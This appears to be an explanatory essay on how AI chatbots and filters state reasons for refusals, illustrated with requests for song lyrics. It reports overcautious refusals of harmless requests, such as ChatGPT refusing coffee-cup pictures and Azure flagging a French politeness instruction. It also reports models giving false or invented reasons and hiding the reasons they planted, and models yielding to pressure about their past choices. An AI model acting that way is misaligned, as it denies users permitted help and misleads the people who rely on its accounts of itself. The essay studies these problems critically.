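A reason for refusing also implies that someone is responsible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by where they put the blame, drawing on research into how people turn each other down. For a request for the lyrics to "WAP", their main types might look like this:

| Type of reason | Possible wording | Where the blame falls |
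|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I don't have access to these lyrics." | The chatbot |
| Policy | "Our copyright rule doesn't let me reproduce lyrics." | The company |
| Ethics | "It would be inappropriate to share this material." | The user's request |
| None | "I can't help with that." | Left open |

The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models or model settings. In 77% of cases, the model wrote a reply that didn't do what the user had asked. In another 2%, the service blocked the request and the model wrote nothing. Of the written refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

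The researchers chose prompts that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, and only ten of the 200 concerned intellectual property, so these percentages don't describe ordinary requests for lyrics. The researchers also counted illegality as an ethical reason, which puts a reply that the request "would infringe copyright" in the same category as one that it "would be degrading". The figures therefore can't show how often a model cites copyright.

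Their rules for labelling the replies distinguish between saying that a request involves sexually explicit content, which only names the category, and saying that it is inappropriate for that reason, which also condemns it. This distinction is more useful for anyone writing a refusal. Both statements tell the user which limit applied, so a company can identify the rule without scolding anyone.

Models vary their wording with the subject. When Li and colleagues grouped kinds of harm by the style of models' refusals, intellectual property formed its own group, apart from sexual and violent material. An attentive user might notice that a chatbot sounds less disapproving about copyright than about sex, and guess the cause of a refusal from its tone. But the researchers analysed only the models' text and didn't ask users how they interpreted it, and ten prompts is a small sample for defining a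 group.

In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, the linguist Zappavigna (2025) found a similar moral tone in chatbots' refusals of "unsafe" requests. These refusals tend to open with an apology and then tell the user what is "important" and "not appropriate". According to Li and colleagues, apologies have since become rarer, falling from more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 to at most 4% by models from early 2026. Disapproval is still common, with GPT-5.3 describing the request as wrong in 61% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82%.

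Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4o an example of a refusal with a reason, which warned that the information could enable harmful activities. A warning like this treats the user as a possible criminal. If many of the reasons in their experiment had this tone, a neutral one such as "we don't reproduce song lyrics because of copyright" might do better than the ones they tested.

### Being taken for a risk

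A stated reason can also misdescribe what the user wanted. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor, though he hadn't asked for medical advice. He said the reply made him feel unsupported and unsure what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user asked about ritual uses of a prayer and found the reply, "I can't break curses for you," insulting.

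Both refusals gave a reason of sorts, which made things worse because it showed the people refused what the system had apparently taken them for. Someone who asks for "WAP" and is told that the chatbot can't provide pornography could feel much the same. "I can't help with that" would at least have hidden the misunderstanding from the person refused.

Several of the users wanted refusals to refer to the system's limits rather than their own behaviour. One felt ashamed when told she had raised something inappropriate, and found a message from Replika, an AI companion app, more positive: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." That message is kinder, but if a fixed rule caused the refusal, it is untrue and might lead the user to try again later. "Our copyright rule doesn't let me reproduce lyrics" also avoids blaming the user, and it is accurate when copyright is the cause.

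The same user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could tell when the chatbot had refused. Gentle refusals seemed "camouflaged" to her, and they spoiled the chatbot's voice more as she kept using it. This is almost the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. But their participants saw a partial answer only once, from a chatbot they had never used before, so people may like hidden refusals until they learn to spot them.

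Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users. Some of them relied on a chatbot as a friend or therapist, so a refusal hurt them more than a missing lyric would hurt most people. The researchers also had only the users' accounts of why the chatbot refused. Still, the student with the computer security textbook was reacting to a similar suspicion.

### Testing whether people know the cause

The studies with human participants measured quite different things:

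| Study | Liking the refusal | Feeling that one understands it | Naming the true cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues | Frustration, usefulness, appropriateness and relevance | No rating reported | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Satisfaction, frustration and several others | In part, through perceived transparency | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Satisfaction and an overall score for the system | No | No |
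| Tang and colleagues | Ratings and interviews | In interviews | No |

None of these studies asked people which rule had stopped them and then checked the answer, and none compared copyright refusals with sexual-content refusals. In two of the experiments, the researchers had arranged the refusals, so there was no true cause to find. The Reddit survey of removed posts had a similar gap.

An experiment could fill this gap with a chatbot whose filters the researchers control. Participants would ask for the lyrics of a copyrighted, explicit song, and the chatbot would refuse them all. For a random third of them, only the reproduction limit would be switched on. For another third it would be only the sexual-content limit, and for the rest it would be both. The researchers would also randomly assign each person one of four messages:

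- A generic refusal.
- A generic refusal with a summary of the song.
- A refusal that names the rule.
- A refusal that names the rule and adds the summary.

Afterwards, participants would rate how satisfied they were and how sure they felt of the cause, and then choose the cause from a list. That last question is too easy by itself, because anyone who has just read the word "copyright" can repeat it. A better test of understanding is to ask what the same chatbot would do with some new requests:

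| New request | Only the reproduction limit | Only the sexual-content limit | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same song without the explicit words | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| The lyrics to "Hey Jude" | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Burns's "Nine Inch Will Please a Lady" | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| A new explicit song on the same theme | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

Someone who understands the refusal should get all four right. A person who can repeat "copyright" but expects a version without the sexual content to be accepted remembers the reason but doesn't understand what it implies.

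Random assignment also gives a known baseline: a third of the guesses made by people who get the generic message should be right. These people have no clue to the cause, so their guesses can't depend on it. If 60% of them blamed sexual content, 25% blamed copyright and 15% blamed both, each group would be right a third of the time, and the same is true of any other split. Answers of "don't know" would lower the figure.

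The split would still be worth knowing because real products don't apply the limits equally often. At the invented rates in the earlier worked example, where copyright alone caused most blocks, the same guesses would be right only about 24% of the time (0.25 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.02).

The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If naming the rule raised the share of people who got all four predictions right from a third to a half, a study with about 140 people per message would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four messages would take about 560 people, slightly fewer than Nahar and colleagues recruited.

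The researchers could also give another 140 people a false reason, such as sexual content when only the reproduction limit was on. Supporters of bare refusals argue that a wrong explanation misleads people more than silence does. If they are right, people given the false reason should feel surer of the cause than those who got the generic message, but be worse at predicting what the chatbot will allow. The researchers would need to tell the people they misled the real cause before they left.

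## Whether a stated reason helps people get round the limit

A stated reason helps people with forbidden requests see what to change, as supporters of bare refusals worry, but it also helps people with innocent requests. A company that only counts how often users reword their requests can't tell the two groups apart.

### What people do after a refusal

Suppose a chatbot refuses to provide the lyrics to "WAP" and gives copyright as the reason. Some users will give up on getting the words there and go to a licensed lyrics site. Others will fix a request that was innocent all along, such as a student who needs only a short quotation. A few may disguise the request in the hope of getting the full lyrics anyway. Only this last group is trying to get round the limit, but all three can leave much the same trace in the company's logs:

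| What the user is doing | Possible next message | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up on the lyrics | "Then what is the song about?" | Another request about the song, which succeeds |
| Fixing an innocent request | "I only need the title line for my essay." | Another request about the song, which succeeds |
| Disguising a forbidden request | The same request in a form meant to hide it | Another request about the song, which may succeed |

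Rewording is also normal when nothing has been refused. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the messages in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 31% of all user messages were new attempts at an earlier request, or 43% if the opening message of each conversation is left out. Most of these attempts told the chatbot what to do differently.

A simple count of successful rewordings could mislead, as an invented example shows. Of 100 people who get a generic refusal, 20 send another message about the song and get an answer, four of them by disguising their request. The company then starts naming copyright as the reason, and 50 in 100 now get an answer on a later attempt, five of them by disguise. The count has risen by 150%, but only one more person has got round the limit. Most of the increase comes from honest users who now know what to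 ask for.

A better measure is whether the later answer contains the protected lyrics. The company could compare answers with known songs, though it would miss any copy its filter can't recognise. Sexual content is harder to check, because a user who tones down a verse until it falls below the threshold has complied with the limit. Someone would have to read the verse to know whether it had really changed.

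### Reddit removals with and without explanations

The best field evidence comes from social media, where researchers can follow what people post after a removal. It applies only loosely to chatbots, because a user who is refused song lyrics wanted the text itself rather than an audience for a post.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Using regression models that adjusted for other recorded factors, they found that users had lower odds of having later posts removed when moderators explained a removal. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots, which is encouraging for companies that would have to automate their explanations.

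In *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, Alsup (2026) describes a similar result from Shan and Qiu's study of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, and the effect was stronger when they received a reason or guidelines.

Fewer removals could mean that people learned to follow the rules or that they learned to avoid detection. Both would look the same in this data, because moderators don't remove violations they fail to detect.

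The same problem affects a much larger study of how the sender, subject and wording of a removal notice relate to what users do next. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million notices sent to 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to show one of three responses:

- Self-censorship, a steep fall in posting.
- Resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals.
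- Compliance, which meant neither of these.

Compliance was highest after notices from bots. On average, the estimated probability of compliance was 0.078 higher than after a notice from a shared moderator-team account, and 0.045 higher than after one from an individual's account. The researchers suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally. The types of violation that bots handled can't fully explain the difference. More than half of their notices concerned account problems that time alone may fix, such as an account being too new, but compliance was also higher for bots within each type of violation.

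Compliance also varied with the subject of the notice, averaging 0.878 after formatting mistakes and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content. The study's breakdown of removal reasons includes only 130 posts removed over copyright.

Long, elaborate notices were associated with more resistance, particularly when the content was harmful or illegal. Warm wording and wording that explained causes were associated with less. This suggests that a refusal should give its reason briefly, though only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances the researchers tested showed a reliable difference.

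Everyone in the data received a notice, so Zhou and colleagues can't show what would have happened without one. They also can't say whether the wording caused the behaviour that followed.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Moderators choose who gets an explanation, and they may favour people who seem sincere. Suppose they remove posts by 1,000 confused newcomers and 1,000 habitual troublemakers, and explain the removal to 80% of the newcomers and 20% of the troublemakers. Suppose also that 10% of the newcomers and 50% of the troublemakers will break the rules again, whether or not they get an explanation.

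Of the 1,000 people who got an explanation, 180 would reoffend (80 newcomers and 100 troublemakers). Of the 1,000 who got none, 420 would (20 newcomers and 400 troublemakers). Explanations would seem to cut reoffending by more than half, even though they had no effect. A regression can correct for this only if the data identifies the troublemakers.

Comparing the same person before and after a removal has a different weakness, because someone who posts an insult during an argument may calm down by the next day anyway. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this by using the delay, often hours, before moderators act on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. It looked at people who kept commenting after breaking a rule but before moderators removed the offending comment. They made a fairer comparison because they had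 already misbehaved but hadn't yet been corrected. Removal reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but the study found no evidence that it made people less toxic, more persuasive or more active.

Facebook's automatic moderation thresholds gave researchers another way to test for causation. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the commenter if its score passed a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so any difference in what the commenters do next is probably due to Facebook's action.

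People broke fewer rules after their comments were deleted. They also posted less, but that effect didn't last as long. Hiding comments had no significant effect. The warning may explain the difference, but deletion is also a harsher penalty, and some people also received a one-day suspension.

Two randomised experiments on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, fit the same pattern. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, analysed 100,000 members in each. In the second, the filter reduced views of offensive posts by 95% without telling the people who posted them, and members went on creating offensive content at the same rate. The researchers expect that telling people would help, but neither experiment tested this.

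A chatbot can't refuse as quietly as Nextdoor filters a post, because the user notices that the lyrics are missing. The Facebook and Nextdoor studies are therefore better evidence about the effect of telling people that a rule has been applied than about the effect of telling them which rule.

### A trial of telling people the rule

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test, a randomised trial with 97,616 Reddit users in 33 communities. Half of them could see a message while drafting if their post broke a community rule, and the software could stop them from submitting it until they fixed the problem. One typical rule required every title to end with a question mark. The other half drafted their posts as usual and risked removal afterwards.

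| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

With guidance, people submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. This is consistent with some people giving up and others fixing their mistakes. Some of the posts that stayed up may have broken a rule unnoticed, but this probably isn't the main explanation, since the guided group's posts also drew 9% fewer reports and 36% more upvotes.

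Among people who submitted a post, human moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those who had guidance. This was the one sign of evasion, and the researchers suspect that some users learned just enough about a rule to get past the automatic checks while still breaking it.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Across everyone in the trial, removals by human moderators rose by only 2.7%, which could easily have been chance. The two figures are consistent if guidance led about 13% fewer people to post (1.027 ÷ 1.177 ≈ 0.87). If it mostly put off careful people, the rest would have had a higher removal rate even if nobody had learned how to get round the rules. The researchers acknowledge that comparing only those who posted may be biased.

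Reddit's guidance often revealed the exact rule, which is much more than a chatbot reveals by saying "copyright". Even so, the gains from honest corrections are clearer in the results than any increase in evasion. But most of the rules concerned harmless matters, so the trial provides little evidence about people who badly want something dangerous.

### The price of opacity

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decisions about people who change their behaviour to get the result they want. The usual example is a bank that sets a rule for who gets a loan. Applicants then change their details to meet the rule if the loan is worth the effort, even in ways that don't make them more likely to repay. A bank that expects this sets a stricter rule than it otherwise would.

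Much of this research assumes that applicants know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when applicants have to guess it, for instance from their friends' results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the decision-maker's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the decision-maker makes more errors by keeping the rule secret.

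In a hypothetical example, ten loan applicants have credit scores of 35, 40, 45, 48, 50, 55, 60, 65, 69 and 75. The bank wants to lend to the six whose original score is 50 or more. Anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points without becoming a better borrower, but nobody raises it more than they think necessary. The table shows what happens with two different cutoffs, each either public or secret. When the cutoff is secret, everyone guesses two points too low.

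| Bank's bar | What applicants believe | Wrongly refused | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, public | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, secret | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| 50, public | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 50, secret | 48 | 0 | 0 |

A public bar of 70 works perfectly because everyone who started at 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can. When the bank hides the bar, four good applicants raise their scores to 68 and stop, while the one with 69 sees no need to do anything. The bank refuses all five, so hiding the bar causes five errors in ten decisions, even though the applicants' guess was nearly right.

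Secrecy can also reduce the bank's mistakes, as it does with the lower bar of 50. Four weak applicants can reach that bar when it is public, but they stop at 48 when it is secret, so the bank makes no mistakes. This depends on their guessing too low. If they all guessed 52, the four would get their loans.

Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy must increase errors whenever it turns away more than twice as many people as the public rule misjudges. Suppose a bank's public rule gets 3% of all decisions wrong, and keeping the rule secret means that 10% of all applicants are refused instead of accepted. Secrecy can correct at most the 3% that were wrong, so at least 7% of applicants are newly misjudged, and the overall error rate rises by at least four percentage points.

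In the simulation, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 0.5 when each person had seen only a few decisions. The increase levelled off at about 0.3, even when people could estimate the rule closely. With 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 percentage points to 4 as applicants saw more examples. People with few contacts on the site were more likely to guess the rule badly and lose a loan they deserved.

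A sexual-content filter's threshold is similar to the bank's bar. Suppose a company makes the filter stricter because it expects users to try to get round it, and also hides what the filter looks for. A songwriter with an acceptable verse may then tone down the wrong part and be refused again, even though the company meant to serve users like them.

The model fits copyright less well because a user can't make "WAP" any less protected by asking differently, whereas an applicant can raise a credit score. The model also counts every error as equally bad. Wrongly refusing a love song is much less serious than wrongly providing a dangerous procedure, so a company might reasonably withhold its reasons for refusing the most harmful requests, even if doing so has serious drawbacks.

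### What each kind of reason gives away

Telling users that a recent hit is copyrighted reveals very little. It does save some effort for someone determined to get the lyrics, because they now know not to bother trying to get round the sexual-content filter.

Stating the reason might even help the company legally, because the Munich court left an opening for companies whose users provoke the output. A user who disguises a request after learning that copyright forbids it looks more like they provoked the output than one who simply asks for a chorus. No court in the cases above has ruled on that situation.

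The message "This was judged sexual" is more useful to someone trying to get past the filter, because they can make the text less explicit. With lyrics about consenting adults, though, the company often wants a less explicit version. The word "judged" also implies that the filter could be wrong, so a user whose verse about breastfeeding set it off knows what to dispute.

Unlike a stated reason, an exact score gives the user new information after every attempt. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Saying whether copyright, sexual content or both caused a refusal gives at most 1.6 bits, and repeating the same reason adds nothing. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 has 101 possible values, so it can give up to 6.7 bits each time. Bits don't measure usefulness, but a score also shows whether the user's last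 change helped, which a stated reason does not.

The same trade-off appears in security research on AI agents. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) note in *FORK* that a fixed refusal can leave honest users stuck, while an explanation can help an attacker choose what to try next. But withholding details doesn't strengthen a weak filter, and Suno's limits on copyrighted lyrics have reportedly failed too.

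The matched phrase is the most specific reason a company can give, but whether showing it reveals blocked text depends on who supplied that text. If a songwriter pastes in her own draft and the filter finds a line from an existing song, showing her the line lets her rewrite or license it without giving her any lyrics she didn't already have. If the match is in an answer that the user hasn't seen, quoting it would reveal part of what the filter stopped. The company could name the song instead, if its filter records the title.

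| Reason given | What an honest user can do | What someone trying to evade the limit learns | Likely cost for song lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is copyrighted" | Find a licensed source or correct a mistake | That cleaner wording won't help | Very low |
| "This was judged sexual" | Tone down the text or dispute the judgement | That explicitness is the obstacle | Low for adult material |
| Exact score | See how close the text is to the threshold | Whether each change helped | Higher, and it grows with each attempt |
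| Matched phrase | Rewrite or license that line | Which words the filter recognised | Low if the user supplied the text, higher otherwise |

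## Whether the system can state the true reason

A user who gets a refusal without a reason can ask the chatbot why, and it will usually answer. But if separate software blocked the lyrics, the model may have no record of what happened, in which case its explanation is a guess.

A language model writes each reply from the text it receives, normally the conversation so far plus any instructions from the app. A filter reports its result to the app, and unless the app copies that result into the conversation, the model has only a request for "WAP", perhaps a few words of an unfinished answer, and a question about a block. It produces an explanation that fits this text, much as users do on forums, but people expect a chatbot to know why it stopped.

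When a filter stops a request before it reaches the model, the model can't explain the block because it never received the request. *EnigmaForge* (2026), which tests models on questions hidden in stories, reports that a filter stopped 585 of 600 prompts before they reached Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, so the puzzles weren't too hard for it. Li and colleagues describe such a block as "not even realized in the model's voice", but a user who sees it in the same chat window has little reason to notice that the model didn't write it.

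### "Flower of Scotland"

The Scottish Sun asked ChatGPT for the full lyrics of "Flower of Scotland", which Scottish fans sing at football and rugby matches. ChatGPT stopped after two lines and warned that continuing might violate its terms of use or policies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT takes on unexpected role of cultural gatekeeper*. The Decoder tried the same request and got the same result.

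The Decoder then asked ChatGPT for the reason. ChatGPT couldn't give a specific one and stressed that the anthem wasn't problematic. The possible violations it listed were copyright, inappropriate content, misinformation, and sensitive material about political or historical conflicts. The Decoder also asked whether the lyrics were critical or inappropriate. ChatGPT replied that people don't generally consider them offensive, though they reflect old conflicts between Scotland and England, but this answer also broke off.

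Copyright is the most likely cause, though this is an inference because OpenAI had not answered the Scottish Sun's questions. The song is about a battle in 1314 and many people think it is traditional, but Roy Williamson of the folk group the Corries wrote it in the 1960s. He died in 1990, so it stays under copyright in Britain until the end of 2060. If copyright was the cause, ChatGPT did list the true reason, but it also listed three wrong ones and didn't indicate which was more probable, so a Scottish nationalist could easily have picked the one about political conflict.

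In the OpenAI forum post *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, a user reported asking for a chant several times and getting refusals whose reasons contradicted each other. Someone in another country used the same prompt within minutes and received the whole text. The user suspected that OpenAI was treating their account differently and asked how anyone could begin to debug this.

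This is one person's report, and the user may have been wrong about the chant. They called it "open-domain" text, but "Unlimited Blade Works" comes from the 2004 Japanese game *Fate/stay night* and is probably under copyright, so one of the contradictory reasons may have been correct. Models also vary their answers to the same prompt, which could explain the other person's success even if the two user accounts did not differ. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* also found that models' stated reasons for refusing, which included company policy and legal risks such as copyright, seemed inconsistent across similar content.

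Chatbots also guess at the reasons for decisions that have nothing to do with filters. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok told users it had been suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). It also suggested technical bugs and X's policy on hateful conduct as possible reasons. Musk, who had an interest in playing the matter down, replied that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was probably right, since X had made the decision outside the model.

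A guess about the reason for a refusal can be good if the conversation contains a clue. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) began 30 conversations with ChatGPT by asking it to remove the watermark from a copyrighted photo, which it refused to do. In each conversation, DeVilling then asked for four harmless pictures, such as a coffee cup on a table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests and cited its content policies. In ten conversations without the watermark request, it produced all 40 pictures.

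In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusal to the earlier requests, writing in one that "It isn't about kitchens". This explanation fits the experiment well. But ChatGPT suggested starting a new conversation, the one remedy that reliably worked, only four times. In another conversation, it recommended asking for a completely original abstract pattern, although requests for an abstract pattern failed in 28 of the 30 conversations. Users had no way to tell which advice was sound.

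### What models can report about themselves

When the model writes the refusal itself, the cause is at least inside the model, but researchers disagree about how well the model can report it.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then made the same request in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. The topics included weapons and fraud but neither copyright nor sexual content. The test also covered only whether a model would refuse, so a model could correctly predict that it would refuse to provide "WAP" without being able to identify the rule behind the refusal.

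The most encouraging evidence on reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured what share of the second model's errors the explanation removed:

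(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would remove a quarter of them. Explanations from other models that had reached the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain information that other models lack.

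However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The same test would work for lyrics. If a model cites only copyright for withholding "WAP" but then refuses Burns's bawdy public-domain song as too explicit, copyright was at best an incomplete reason for the first refusal.

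Smaller models are worse at stating the true reason. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and list what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific answers, the fact listed as missing was in the profile.

A filter that cuts off an answer also interferes with the model from outside, and models rarely report such interference. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, used software to replace the word "the" in answers from 19 open models as they wrote. The models stated that a word had been swapped in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they did mention the odd word, they usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or the user's question. One apologised for "Rowboat" and added "My mistake!" The study left out the largest commercial models, which might do better.

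In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason in the private notes that some models write before answering. In one version, they planted an instruction to leave *Ulysses* off a list of great novels because of its explicit sexual content. In another, the reason was hatred of humans. They then asked the model why the book was missing. The table shows how often models admitted the planted reason, averaged over 50 such lists.

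| Model | Outrageous reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The rest of the time, the models mostly made up respectable explanations, such as wanting a more diverse list. Hao and colleagues used a strict definition of admitting the reason, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Copyright is a respectable reason, so a model might be more likely to state it, but the models often left out even plausible reasons.

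People can also give reasons for choices they did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers, then secretly showed them the other one and asked them to justify their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps. When Wu told 15 models, without pressing them, that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost never accepted it. Some apparently relied on checking their earlier written reasoning. When that text was removed from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false choice rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models also gave way when Wu openly pressed them to change their minds. A user who insists that the swearing in "WAP" caused the refusal could therefore get a chatbot to agree.

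*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports some evidence of real self-knowledge. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the pattern for a concept directly to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The best Claude models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, he forced a model to answer with an irrelevant word, "bread". The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also added the pattern for bread beforehand, it accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for choosing it.

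Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models are monitoring themselves when they report a planted concept. They found that four open models often reported one when only the prompt's wording had steered them towards it. The models may have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

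The dispute over how well models know their own workings hardly matters when a separate filter causes the refusal, because even a model with perfect knowledge of itself couldn't report a decision that a different program had made.

### An accurate label for a harmless sentence

A filter's own label can also mislead the user. On 1 March 2025, a developer using GPT-4o through Azure reported that Azure had blocked an instruction in French. The instruction told a chatbot to begin by asking whether the user preferred *vouvoiement* or *tutoiement*, the formal or informal word for "you" (Pierre-Yves, 2025, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*). Azure labelled the text "Sexual (medium)", the second-highest of its four severity levels.

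Pierre-Yves had also seen blocks on neutral sentences about personal preferences and the workplace, and found them much more common in French than in English. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff answered that the filters err on the side of caution and that nuances of language can cause mistakes, but didn't explain what was wrong with that particular sentence.

If an app had passed the label on, it could truthfully have told the user "Our filter rated this as sexual," but not "This message is sexual," because the text was a lesson in French manners. The first wording also makes it clear that the filter may have made a mistake, so the user is less likely to search the lesson for something indecent.

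How often such a label is wrong depends on what people use the app for. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter catches 95% of sexual messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. In a workplace app where one message in 1,000 is sexual, it would flag 95 sexual messages and about 500 non-sexual ones out of every 100,000, so only about 16% of its "sexual" labels would be correct. In an app where half the messages are explicit lyrics, 99.5% of those labels would be correct. The workplace app should therefore be much more tentative about the same label.

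### When both filters would stop the song

The song "WAP" could set off both the sexual-content filter and the reproduction filter, which makes "the reason" for a refusal hard to define. The usual test of a cause is whether the result would have been different without it. If the company switched off either filter, the other would still stop the song, so by this test neither filter caused the refusal, which can't be right. A more useful rule for a refusal notice is to count as a reason every filter that would have stopped the song by itself.

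A notice that names only the first filter triggered can be true and still mislead the user. For example, a user told that the problem is explicit language may remove the swearing and then be blocked for copyright. If the notice names copyright instead, a music publisher with a licence for the song may get past the copyright filter and then be blocked for sexual content.

A company that can give only one reason for a refusal should give the one that rewording can't fix. At the invented rates used earlier, 720 of 920 blocked requests were blocked for copyright alone, 180 for both reasons and 20 for sexual content alone. If the app always reported sexual content first, it would give that reason to 200 people, and 180 of them would clean up the lyrics and still be blocked. If it reported copyright first, only the 20 people whom a cleaner version could help would be told about sexual content.

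| Notice | What the system has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first cause | Which filter reacted first | The user may fix one problem and meet the other |
| All causes | The result of every filter on the whole text | The answer may stop before every filter has checked it |
| "One or more of these" | The full list of possible causes | The user doesn't know which one to act on |

Naming every cause is best for the user when every filter has returned a result. But the sexual-content result may be missing if the reproduction filter stopped the lyrics to "WAP" early. The company could let the model finish the song without showing it to the user and then check all of it, but that would mean making a full copy of the lyrics just to explain why it can't provide them. It is simpler to name the known cause and say that the other check wasn't completed.

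A notice that lists possible reasons and says "one or more of these" applies is the easiest to keep true, as long as the list is complete. For "WAP", it is better than a generic message because it mentions copyright, which some users might never have considered. It works badly for clean songs, because someone who asked for "Hey Jude" would read that the lyrics might be sexually explicit. The list ChatGPT gave for "Flower of Scotland" was confusing in the same way.

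### What a truthful notice needs

A reason code has to keep its meaning from the filter to the screen. It should allow two causes at once, and it should include an "unknown" value so that the app doesn't have to infer a cause from an empty field. It should also record whether the filter stopped the request or the answer, to avoid misleading titles such as the "Bad request" that the Cursor user saw.

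The app also has to tell the model about the block. It could add a short note to the conversation, such as "The reproduction filter stopped the previous answer. The sexual-content check was not complete." If the user then asks what happened, the model can use the note instead of inventing an answer. A small case study by Hao and colleagues suggests this could work. When they put an instruction to omit someone from a list into the user's message rather than the model's private notes, the model correctly attributed the omission to the user's request.

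A note doesn't guarantee an honest answer, because models often hid reasons that were in their own notes. The app should therefore display the reason directly, in fixed wording, and leave the model to answer follow-up questions.

A refusal notice should include only what the filter found. A text match doesn't show who owns the words, so "This answer matched existing lyrics" is safer than "These lyrics are copyrighted". For "WAP", a notice could read: "Our copyright filter stopped this answer because it matched existing lyrics. We hadn't finished checking it for explicit content. Filters make mistakes, which you can report here."

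None of this helps when the model wrote the refusal itself, because no filter reacted and there is no code to pass on. The company can test in advance how well the model's stated reasons predict what it does with similar songs, but for any single refusal, the user has only the model's own explanation.
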